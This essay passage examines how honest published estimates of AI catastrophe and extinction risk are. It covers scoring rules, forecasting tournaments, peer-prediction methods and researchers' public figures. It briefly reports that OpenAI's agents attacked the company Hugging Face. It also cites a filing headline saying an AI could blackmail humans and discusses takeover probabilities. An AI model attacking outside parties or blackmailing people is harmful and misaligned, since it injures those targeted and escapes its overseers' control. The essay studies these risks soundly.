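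AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the stated probability refers to literal extinction and how much to a permanent loss of human power, and some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction. Researchers may also rank catastrophe well below other concerns. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. AI Impacts reports that this survey had a 4% response rate. Its result is compatible with the others, because a person can put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

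## Forecasting panels on questions that may never be resolved

AI Impacts pays its respondents the same amount whatever they answer. Forecasting tournaments and panels pay people more for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to be candid. This works for questions about next year's AI systems, but for questions about extinction the organisers have to base payment on something other than the outcome.

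### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If their credence is *p* and they state *q*, they expect a penalty of

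*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what they say, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so they do best by stating their credence. The table shows what someone with a credence of 10% can expect.

| Stated probability | Expected penalty | Expected penalty if nobody collects it when the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0 |
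| 5% | 0.0925 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.036 |

The last column describes extinction. A forecaster can be penalized only if humanity survives, and in that case the best answer is always 0%, so even someone with a credence of 60% would do best to say 0%.

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most forecasters alive, but the institution that owes them money might not survive. If a forecaster whose credence in such a catastrophe is 10% thinks the institution would have a 50% chance of surviving it, they maximize their expected payment by reporting 5.3%.

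Even when the scheme works, the penalty for shading a forecast slightly is very small. A researcher who believes 10% but reports 5% adds only 0.0025 to their expected penalty. If a penalty of 1 costs $1,000, that is $2.50, which the researcher might willingly pay to avoid sounding alarmist.

People often have a range in mind, not a single figure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a proper scoring rule then rewards stating the mean of the range, which may not be what we would call the person's belief. A forecaster who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible would score best on average by saying 3.7%, although two of the three figures are well below that.

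### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. Participants explained their forecasts to each other and could earn money by persuading others. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, it rewarded participants on those questions for predicting one another's forecasts.

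| Median probability by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The regulator who acts when the risk reaches 5% would impose a rule if they relied on the experts' estimate of catastrophe, but would do nothing if they relied on the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter put the risk of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

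*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not bring the two sides much closer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. This finding suggests that the disagreement was sincere, but people defending a number they didn't believe would also have refused to move.

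By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
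| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but extrapolating past trends also beat most individuals. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A regulator could therefore have learned very little from forecasters' records about whether 3% or 0.38% was more credible.

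### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current panel, LEAP, began in June 2025 and sends its members new questions roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

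Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000. Both can also win prizes for accurate forecasts, judged by proper scoring rules, and for well-argued explanations. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few can encourage extreme forecasts, as the contests among economists did.

The institute publishes results by group and quotes members' explanations anonymously, so a member who gives an embarrassing figure faces little public pressure. The organisers can still link answers to people, because they pay members and track their views over time. Members can also compare their forecasts with others', which could encourage herding when the institute repeats a question.

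About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to Effective Altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The movement tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Giving these respondents less weight did not meaningfully change the main results, but those results concerned AI progress and its effects on society, not extinction. Open Philanthropy, which lists risks from advanced AI among its funding priorities, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 for the panel.

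In a later survey, the experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A different panel of 272 experts, surveyed in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, gave much higher figures. They considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But they counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which probably explains much of the difference. They answered anonymously over three rounds and saw their peers' reasoning in between, so they too could learn from each other or herd.

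LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that 33% meant 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them already.

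The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares members' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. People who take evidence seriously should revise their forecasts in this way, but we can infer little from these revisions about the members' candour on extinction, where no test result can show that they were wrong.

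Some of LEAP's questions require members to predict each other's answers. In one, experts estimated what percentage of other members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of members to call it rapid, would have given the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would call it rapid.

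### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what others will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose it for questions that will take decades to resolve. An organiser randomly divides forecasters with excellent records into two teams, and each person predicts the median of the other team's answers. Suppose the second team answers 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 20%, so its median is 5%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, a first-team member who said 6% is penalised 0.0001, and one who said 25% is penalised 0.04. The organiser can pay everyone the next day, so payment doesn't depend on whether humanity survives.

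In theory, forecasters can do no better than to study the question and state their own conclusion, because the other team should reach roughly the same answer if it is equally capable and has the same evidence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this requires rules to prevent teams from colluding or settling on an easy guess.

It also requires forecasters to expect others to share their conclusion. A laboratory employee might have seen worrying test results that nobody else on either team knows about. If they believe the risk is 30% but expect the other team to say 5%, they maximise their pay by saying 5%. The median then doesn't reflect the employee's evidence, which would be especially useful to a regulator.

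A shared convention can also keep everybody's evidence out of their reports. Suppose all the forecasters believe the probability is 10% but remember that an earlier tournament reported 3%. If each expects the others to say 3%, they all say 3%, both medians are 3%, and everyone gets a perfect score. They would be paid just as well if they all said 10%, but anyone who switches alone loses money.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters could now use the 2022 tournament's published medians as a starting point. Later forecasts might then move closer together because they share that starting point, and a reader could mistake this for growing agreement about the evidence.

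In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from conventional scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results but doubt that they apply to questions about extinction. More work on a pandemic question probably brings a forecaster closer to the truth, and so closer to the forecasts of others who work hard. If there is little evidence to find about extinction, more work may not help, and the easiest way to predict other people's forecasts is to look up their previous ones.

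Karger and colleagues also suggest asking forecasters for their own forecast and their prediction of the other team's median. Someone who forecasts 20% but predicts a median of 3% reveals a disagreement that would be hidden if they gave only the second number. Their own forecast still earns no reward until the question resolves, so this method lets people be candid without rewarding them for it.

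### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, designed a method that pays people for their own opinion even when nobody can check it. Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, explains that each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each option. A respondent who picks answer *k* then receives

log(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

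Here *x*ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the share this respondent predicted, and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for answer *k*. The first part is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is a penalty for predicting the shares badly, and is zero for a perfect prediction.

The method works because people's own opinions give them evidence about other people's. Suppose a large survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. Everyone knows that the field is either worried, with 60% privately thinking the risk is that high, or calm, with 20% thinking so. They initially consider the two equally likely. A researcher who thinks the risk is at least 10% treats their own view as a sample of one, raises the chance of a worried field to 75%, and expects 50% of researchers to say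 yes. A researcher who thinks the risk is lower expects only 33% to say yes.

Each therefore expects their own opinion to be more common than the average prediction suggests. If everyone else is honest, the first part of the formula gives these expected scores:

| Researcher's real opinion | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Below 10% | −0.28 | 0.05 |

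Both kinds of researcher do better by telling the truth, including those in the minority. Under a plain majority vote or reciprocal scoring, those in the minority would gain by moving their answers towards the most common view.

Prelec's proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and care only about their score. Later versions relax some of these assumptions, but a researcher worried about a grant or a headline cares about more than the score. The payment for a good score would have to be large enough to outweigh such concerns, and the method would work best in an anonymous survey.

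The first part of the formula can also help find a correct answer. Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 67% said yes. On average, respondents had predicted that 23% would say no, but 33% did. The correct answer was surprisingly common because the people who knew it also knew that most others would get it wrong.

In an unpublished study of voters before an American election, the people with the lowest truth-serum scores were also poor at predicting their own behaviour. This is evidence that the scores can identify less reliable answers, but not that paying by the formula makes people more honest. Few respondents could work out the formula's incentives. In one survey about questionable research practices, Prelec and two colleagues used what he calls the "intimidation" method, telling participants that truthful answers would increase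 a donation made on their behalf and that they didn't need to understand how.

None of these tests involved a risk that nobody knows how to calculate. If 30% of AI researchers said the risk was at least 10%, but they had predicted that only 20% would, the worried view would be surprisingly common. Worried researchers might know something that others don't, as the people who knew Pennsylvania's capital did. Or they might have kept their views to themselves in public, so that everyone underestimated their number. In that case, the survey would be a good way to detect hidden opinions but would not show that they were correct.

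The truth serum can also reward a shared convention, because the formula depends only on how often people choose each answer, not on what the answer means. Suppose a survey offers 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and all respondents have credences of 3%, 10% or 30%. If the convention is to state the next figure down, they answer 1%, 3% and 10%. Their scores are the same as if they had all been honest, and someone who believes 10% and says so can expect to score lower, because others use that answer to mean 30%. This is consistent with Prelec's theorem, under which honesty is the only strict equilibrium apart from ones in which people swap the labels. The truth serum would therefore not reveal understatement that all respondents share.

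Murphy and colleagues say that LEAP used neither method in its first three surveys. They planned to try scoring members against each other's answers later, and were running experiments to choose a method.

### Would honest estimates be worth having?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who has neither records of similar events nor a trusted theory can offer only a good track record as a reason to believe the forecast. If nobody has a sound basis for a probability of extinction, even a method that made every expert answer honestly would only collect guesses, so the effort spent on getting honest answers seems misplaced.

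Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe is reliable. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe them, because the skill doesn't obviously transfer. Scores can also conceal large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably, by Brier score, that this forecaster is worse.

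That number depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If the true chances were one in a million, probably none would happen. If they really were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore expose this kind of exaggeration. But someone would still have to show that skill in forecasting those 300 events carried over to forecasting extinction by AI, which is the harder part of the objection.

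Narayanan and Kapoor argue that pooling forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters may share the same biases. They also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify the estimate behind the policy. When they republished their essay in autumn 2026, they said that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

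The best reply is that a regulator has to decide anyway. For the regulator with the 5% threshold, doing nothing amounts to judging that the risk is below 5%, and no validated method supports that judgement either. A commenter on the original essay similarly argued that if forecasts are this unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

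Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments should prefer policies that do some good however high or low the risk is, such as preparing for economic disruption. This is sensible when such policies are available, but it doesn't help the regulator decide whether to adopt a costly rule that is worthwhile only if the risk is high.

Their argument does limit how much an honest estimate should change anyone's view. But experts' credences seem to reflect some evidence, so a survey has some information value, which shading can destroy. AI experts anticipated AI progress better than superforecasters did, so they probably know something relevant to how soon dangerous systems might exist. They may know much less about whether people will lose control of such systems. A regulator could reasonably let an honest median of 10% raise their own estimate from 3% to 4% or 5%, but not to 10%.

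Narayanan advises LEAP, co-wrote its white paper, and calls the project extremely valuable. This fits his argument, because most of LEAP's questions are about things people can eventually check, such as test results and electricity use. But LEAP has also produced estimates of catastrophe, such as the 2% by 2050, and by his own reasoning policymakers should not rely on those.

### Who gains from a high or a low number?

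Sceptics of the experts' figures often say that safety researchers benefit from high estimates, since their funding and standing depend on the danger being real. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high P(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. It is equally plausible that general forecasters benefit from low estimates, since their reputation depends on not being carried away by dramatic scenarios, and someone who says 0.4% will look right in every year without a catastrophe.

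Such stories are not very convincing, because they are too easy to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that general forecasters are also biased toward high estimates, because the forecasting community overlaps with Effective Altruism and worry about AI may attract people to forecasting. So the same group could be biased in either direction, depending on which motive one emphasises.

The tournament's resolved questions provide slightly better evidence. Superforecasters gave low probabilities to rapid AI progress on these questions too, where an insincere low figure would have hurt their scores. They probably expected less change, and the same tendency could explain some of their low extinction estimates. The specialists expected more change, both in AI and in other fields. The median specialist thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while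 the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. People who choose a field may honestly overestimate how fast it will move, and in AI that tendency happened to make their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters'.

Sincere differences could therefore account for much of the gap between 3% and 0.38%, though these data can't show how much. The institute could learn more by telling a random half of its panel that it would publish their names next to their extinction estimates. If safety researchers in that half gave higher figures than those in the other half, and superforecasters gave lower ones, that would support both stories.

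Another option is to use AI models as forecasters, since they have no careers to protect. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard that combines forecasts of catastrophic risk from several leading models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. The models may also repeat figures that researchers have stated publicly, whether or not the researchers believed them.

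## Named researchers and their public numbers, 2016 to 2026

Researchers who state a risk estimate under their own name do not have the privacy of an anonymous survey, and no scoring rule rewards them for accuracy. Some colleagues have accused them of giving figures that are too low, and some critics have accused them of giving figures that are too high. Most of the direct evidence about strategic misreporting in AI risk estimates comes from these disputes.

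### A charge of low-balling

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith circulated a draft report on whether AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. His best guess was a single-digit percentage. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought this was much too low, and also worried more generally that people in the effective altruism movement had a record of "low-balling" AI risk in their public writing.

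One of Bensinger's examples came from Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, within 20 years. Bensinger accepted that a lower bound is easier to defend than an exact figure and may be enough to justify acting. But readers don't learn the writer's actual estimate from it, and they tend to remember the lowest number in the range. Someone with a credence of 10% and someone with 60% can both say "at least 10%", so lower bounds can produce pooling without anyone saying anything false.

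The other example came from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. In 2017 it put the risk of a severe, possibly existential, catastrophe from AI within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. That same year Bensinger had estimated, partly from private correspondence, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a figure above 10%. He was asking about the chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had published a range below most specialists' estimates without telling readers about the disagreement.

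Neither example proves shading. Karnofsky was writing about when powerful AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, and 80,000 Hours may have believed its range. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an organisation could reasonably think a field's researchers are mistaken and still recommend working in that field, though it should say so.

Carlsmith replied that Bensinger's picture of safety researchers outside MIRI was in some tension with his own evidence, which included consulting several of them for the report. The published estimates he had in mind were also lower: 10% by 2100 from the philosopher Toby Ord, and medians of 5% from two surveys. He thought it was dangerous both to exaggerate for the sake of caution and to understate to avoid sounding alarmist, and said he had tried to do neither. His own low and high estimates were 0.1% and 40%, so his best guess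 alone doesn't show how unsure he was.

Another participant doubted that Bensinger's 80% had ever been accurate and offered to bet on it if they could first agree on who counted as a safety researcher. A survey could settle that bet, but not a bet about extinction.

Bensinger later ran such a survey, the 44-person one from the opening section, whose median was 30%. So at least half the respondents were well above 10%, but we can't tell from the median whether four fifths were. One participant thought the answers were somewhat lower than Bensinger had expected and higher than those Carlsmith seemed to have heard from his advisers. Both men had been judging the field from private conversations, and they may have talked to different people.

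### How a worried field can form without shading

The same participant described two camps. One, which included Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours, gave about 3%, and the other, the safety researchers, gave about 30%. Either camp could have been biased. People in the first could protect their own credibility, or their organisation's, by giving a low figure, and people in the second had chosen their work because they were worried.

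Self-selection alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about AI risk and sincerely form the following views.

| Credence | People | Share who take a job in AI safety | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| 10% | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The median credence is 2% among all 1,000 people and 50% among the 86 who become safety researchers. A survey of those 86 would measure their views accurately but would be a poor guide to what people conclude after studying the arguments.

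It is less clear what a reader should do about this. If people's credences differ because of random errors, those with the largest upward errors go into AI safety and the field's estimate is too high. But if some people understand the subject better and this worries them, the 86 may be closer to the truth than the other 914.

### What listeners conclude from moderate figures

People who worry about AI have also argued over whether to sound moderate. They disagree about how it affects what listeners believe, apart from the question of whether it is honest.

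One argument for giving a moderate figure is that an extreme one makes the speaker less credible. In a debate about how MIRI should present its views, one participant said that a probability of doom above 99% sounds crazy and gives opponents an easy target. The participant suggested saying instead that some experts think 99%, others think 1%, and so collectively nobody knows. Listeners might then settle on something like 50%, which is alarming enough. They would also learn how much experts disagree, which they can't learn from one person's estimate.

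A MIRI employee replied that the organisation speaks only for itself. Its leaders are famously confident, so if they said "we're really not sure", they would mislead listeners about their views.

Describing the range of expert opinion can also mislead listeners if every expert does it. Suppose five experts have credences of 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 99%, which average 33%. If each reports this average instead of their own view, a listener hears 33% five times and may think that five independent judges agree.

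In a 2023 post, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued against moderation. They said that too many people they had talked to wanted progress towards human-level AI to stop but asked for something milder in public so that others would take them seriously. As a result, they reported, people kept telling them that they held a minority view among safety researchers. If so, the moderate speakers protected their own credibility partly by reducing that of anyone who gave a higher figure or asked for more.

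Leahy and Gabe were campaigning for a halt, and several people who replied disputed their account of what others privately believed. They had accused Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, of staying silent. He answered that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. Another commenter put the overall risk at about 35% but thought that well-enforced safety standards could bring it below 5%. Someone with those beliefs can sincerely argue for standards instead of a halt, so a mild policy proposal is poor evidence that its author is hiding a high estimate.

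Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argued in 2025 that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner, so if researchers sound ashamed of their concern, others will treat it as shameful. He also worried that an official who asks a researcher how bad things look, and hears them hesitate between 25% and 90%, may notice only the hesitation and miss that the researcher considers the race to build superintelligence reckless at either figure.

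Some people who responded to Soares had not seen this happen. They knew people who worked on AI legislation and spoke about extreme risks without wavering. One thought officials in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable, not because of how anyone spoke. Both sides were relying on their own conversations. A researcher could test the question by showing randomly chosen listeners either a moderate or a blunt statement, then asking what they think the speaker believes and what most experts believe.

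### Coxon, Hubinger and the Palisade interviews

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of softening their words for the press. Leahy and Gabe had made much the same charge, but Coxon had worked at the companies he was describing. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told WIRED that "endgame" and "crunch time" were literal quotes from colleagues at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label of whistleblower because he thinks he only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

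Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, supported him in public. Hubinger gave his figure of over 10% within a decade. According to The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity*, Marks said that some developers fear extinction within "the next few years". Their statements confirm that people inside the company are afraid, but not that anyone understates this fear to journalists. The two researchers' frankness is slight evidence that not everyone does.

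Some of their qualifications were left out as the story spread. Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models pose no threat of extinction. The Daily Beast wrote that three researchers had warned that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030, although Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years.

Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters article in The Standard. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that he and the rest of the field had a duty "to be direct". SMARTmania reports that he put the chance of extinction at about one half and compared it to a coin toss.

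Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not a representative sample. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, only one interviewee had worked at Anthropic, and at first Palisade published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people hold these views, but not of how many do.

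Public reactions may also have changed what researchers are willing to say. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of the controversy, and describes how ideas that once sounded extreme can become respectable through repetition. If high estimates are now more acceptable, researchers may state higher figures without having changed their minds. But some may have become more worried, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that many former colleagues had contacted him privately with their concerns since that attack.

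### Why a stated 10% is hard to read

As in the earlier example, people may take a researcher's stated 10% to mean 25% if they suspect understatement, or 3.6% if they suspect exaggeration. After Coxon's resignation, people accused the same researchers of both. If a reader thinks a researcher is equally likely to be honest, understating or exaggerating by these amounts, the three possible credences average about 13%, so the reader's best guess hardly changes. But the reader now sees a one in three chance that the researcher's credence is below 5%, the level at which the regulator from earlier sections would act.

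Hearing from more employees doesn't help much if they all have the same motive. Their insistence that they are sincere doesn't help either, because insincere employees would say the same thing. Coxon wrote that this was no "marketing stunt", and Palisade's interviewees made similar claims.

Mary Phuong invites people to distrust her because Google DeepMind pays her, but a salary can be a reason to play the danger down or up, so readers don't know which way to correct for it. A reader who ignores everyone with a financial interest must rely on people who know less about the newest systems, or on campaigners with interests of their own. An honest speaker who expects such suspicion also has a reason to change what they say, as in Morris's model of advisers who fear looking biased.

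Hubinger said "over 10%" and Nanda "at least 10%". Like Karnofsky's figure, these are lower bounds, so either man could agree with Irving's 50% without contradicting himself. If both are honest, this doesn't matter to the regulator with the 5% threshold, since both bounds are above it. But anyone who records both answers as 10% and averages them with other people's may get too low a result.

### Resigning before the shares vest

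An audience can learn more from an act that an insincere person would be unlikely to copy. In the following invented example, a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee is seriously worried about extinction.

| What the employee does | Chance if worried | Chance if not worried | Reader's new estimate that the employee is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly states a risk above 10% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
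| Resigns and gives up valuable shares | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |

Few worried employees resign, but almost no unworried employee would resign and cite the danger as the reason. Such a resignation is therefore much stronger evidence of worry than a statement, although it is rarer.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, employees must stay six months before their shares begin to vest, and he had stayed four. Other researchers who resigned over safety had typically worked for years first, and their shares had already vested.

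However, he still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. In his post he accused OpenAI of recklessness too, which would presumably lower the value of those shares if investors believed him, but could raise it if warnings work as marketing. The post also brought him a huge audience, with more than 115 million views. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, so his resignation is stronger evidence of his own fear than of any misconduct.

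A resignation also doesn't show how likely the person thinks a catastrophe is. One person might resign over a 5% chance and another only over a 60% chance, and Coxon's most widely quoted sentences contain no percentage.

People who stay at AI companies may still be concerned about the risks. According to SMARTmania, Nanda said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced them. Kokotajlo told Reuters that senior people at the companies have convinced themselves that stopping on their own would make things worse. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% could therefore stay for the same reason that someone else leaves, so we can't estimate what employees believe by counting resignations.

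### A warning to investors

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale, which was public on 26 October 2026, warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the filing also says that people "within our organization" had raised such concerns, as had outside researchers, regulators and others.

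Anthropic has more reason to be careful in a prospectus than in an interview, because under American law investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits a material fact. A warning that its products could end in disaster might also put off the people it wanted to buy its shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic questions in the filing whether the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

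But the threat of a lawsuit discourages omission much more than exaggeration. A company may have to compensate investors if a danger it failed to mention materialises, but it risks little by warning of one that never does. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote possibilities. The finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The law also requires some disclosure of risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, so a risk section is not entirely voluntary.

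Anthropic went further than most companies in describing risks to investors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of its filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Some of the difference may reflect a more complicated business or more cautious lawyers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #192*, noted that Anthropic's messaging to investors differs from its other rhetoric, so either account of what the company thinks may be incomplete.

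The sentence about existential risk gives no probability, so a company could sign it truthfully whether it put the risk at 0.1% or 50%. The statement that people inside the organisation had raised the concern is probably more informative, because it describes past events that a court could examine. It supports Coxon's claim that his colleagues were worried, but not his claim that executives hide how worried they are.

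### Lists of public figures

Journalists and researchers often put such estimates side by side. Axios, for example, reported Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction next to Elon Musk's estimate of "as high as 20%" for "the risk". The next table lists other public statements and what each referred to.

| Speaker | Year | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover |
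| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 50% | Doom overall |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | 20% | AI kills everyone |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | 70% | Some sort of catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction |
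| Paul Christiano | 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover if companies build AI as fast as they can |

Kokotajlo gave both of his figures in a single answer on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). Christiano's first two come from a video clip that, according to a commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post, a campaign group showed on a truck near the British Parliament. Someone compiling a list has to choose between such figures. Suppose they include each of these six people once and enter the lower bounds as 10%. The median is 17.5% if they use 15% for Christiano and 20% for Kokotajlo, and 37.5% if they use 50% and 70%. The compiler's choice can therefore more than double the median, even if no one has changed their mind or deliberately misstated their view.

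Christiano's most recent figure is conditional. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give the chance of a takeover as "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano hopes the world will do better than that, so his overall estimate is presumably lower, though he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Listing 50% for him in both 2023 and 2026 would make his view look unchanged, even though the two figures describe different things.

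A second number circulated in November. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel, the host, as saying that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. That is the probability that such a system exists, not that it takes over. In the interview passage that thezvi quotes, Christiano says only that there is "a reasonable chance".

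Some retellings of other estimates keep about the same number but describe a more extreme event. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it. The survey question also counted a permanent and severe loss of human power, which people could survive. Nolan describes Amodei's figure as a 10–25% probability that AI destroys humanity, but the 25% Amodei gave Axios was for things going very badly.

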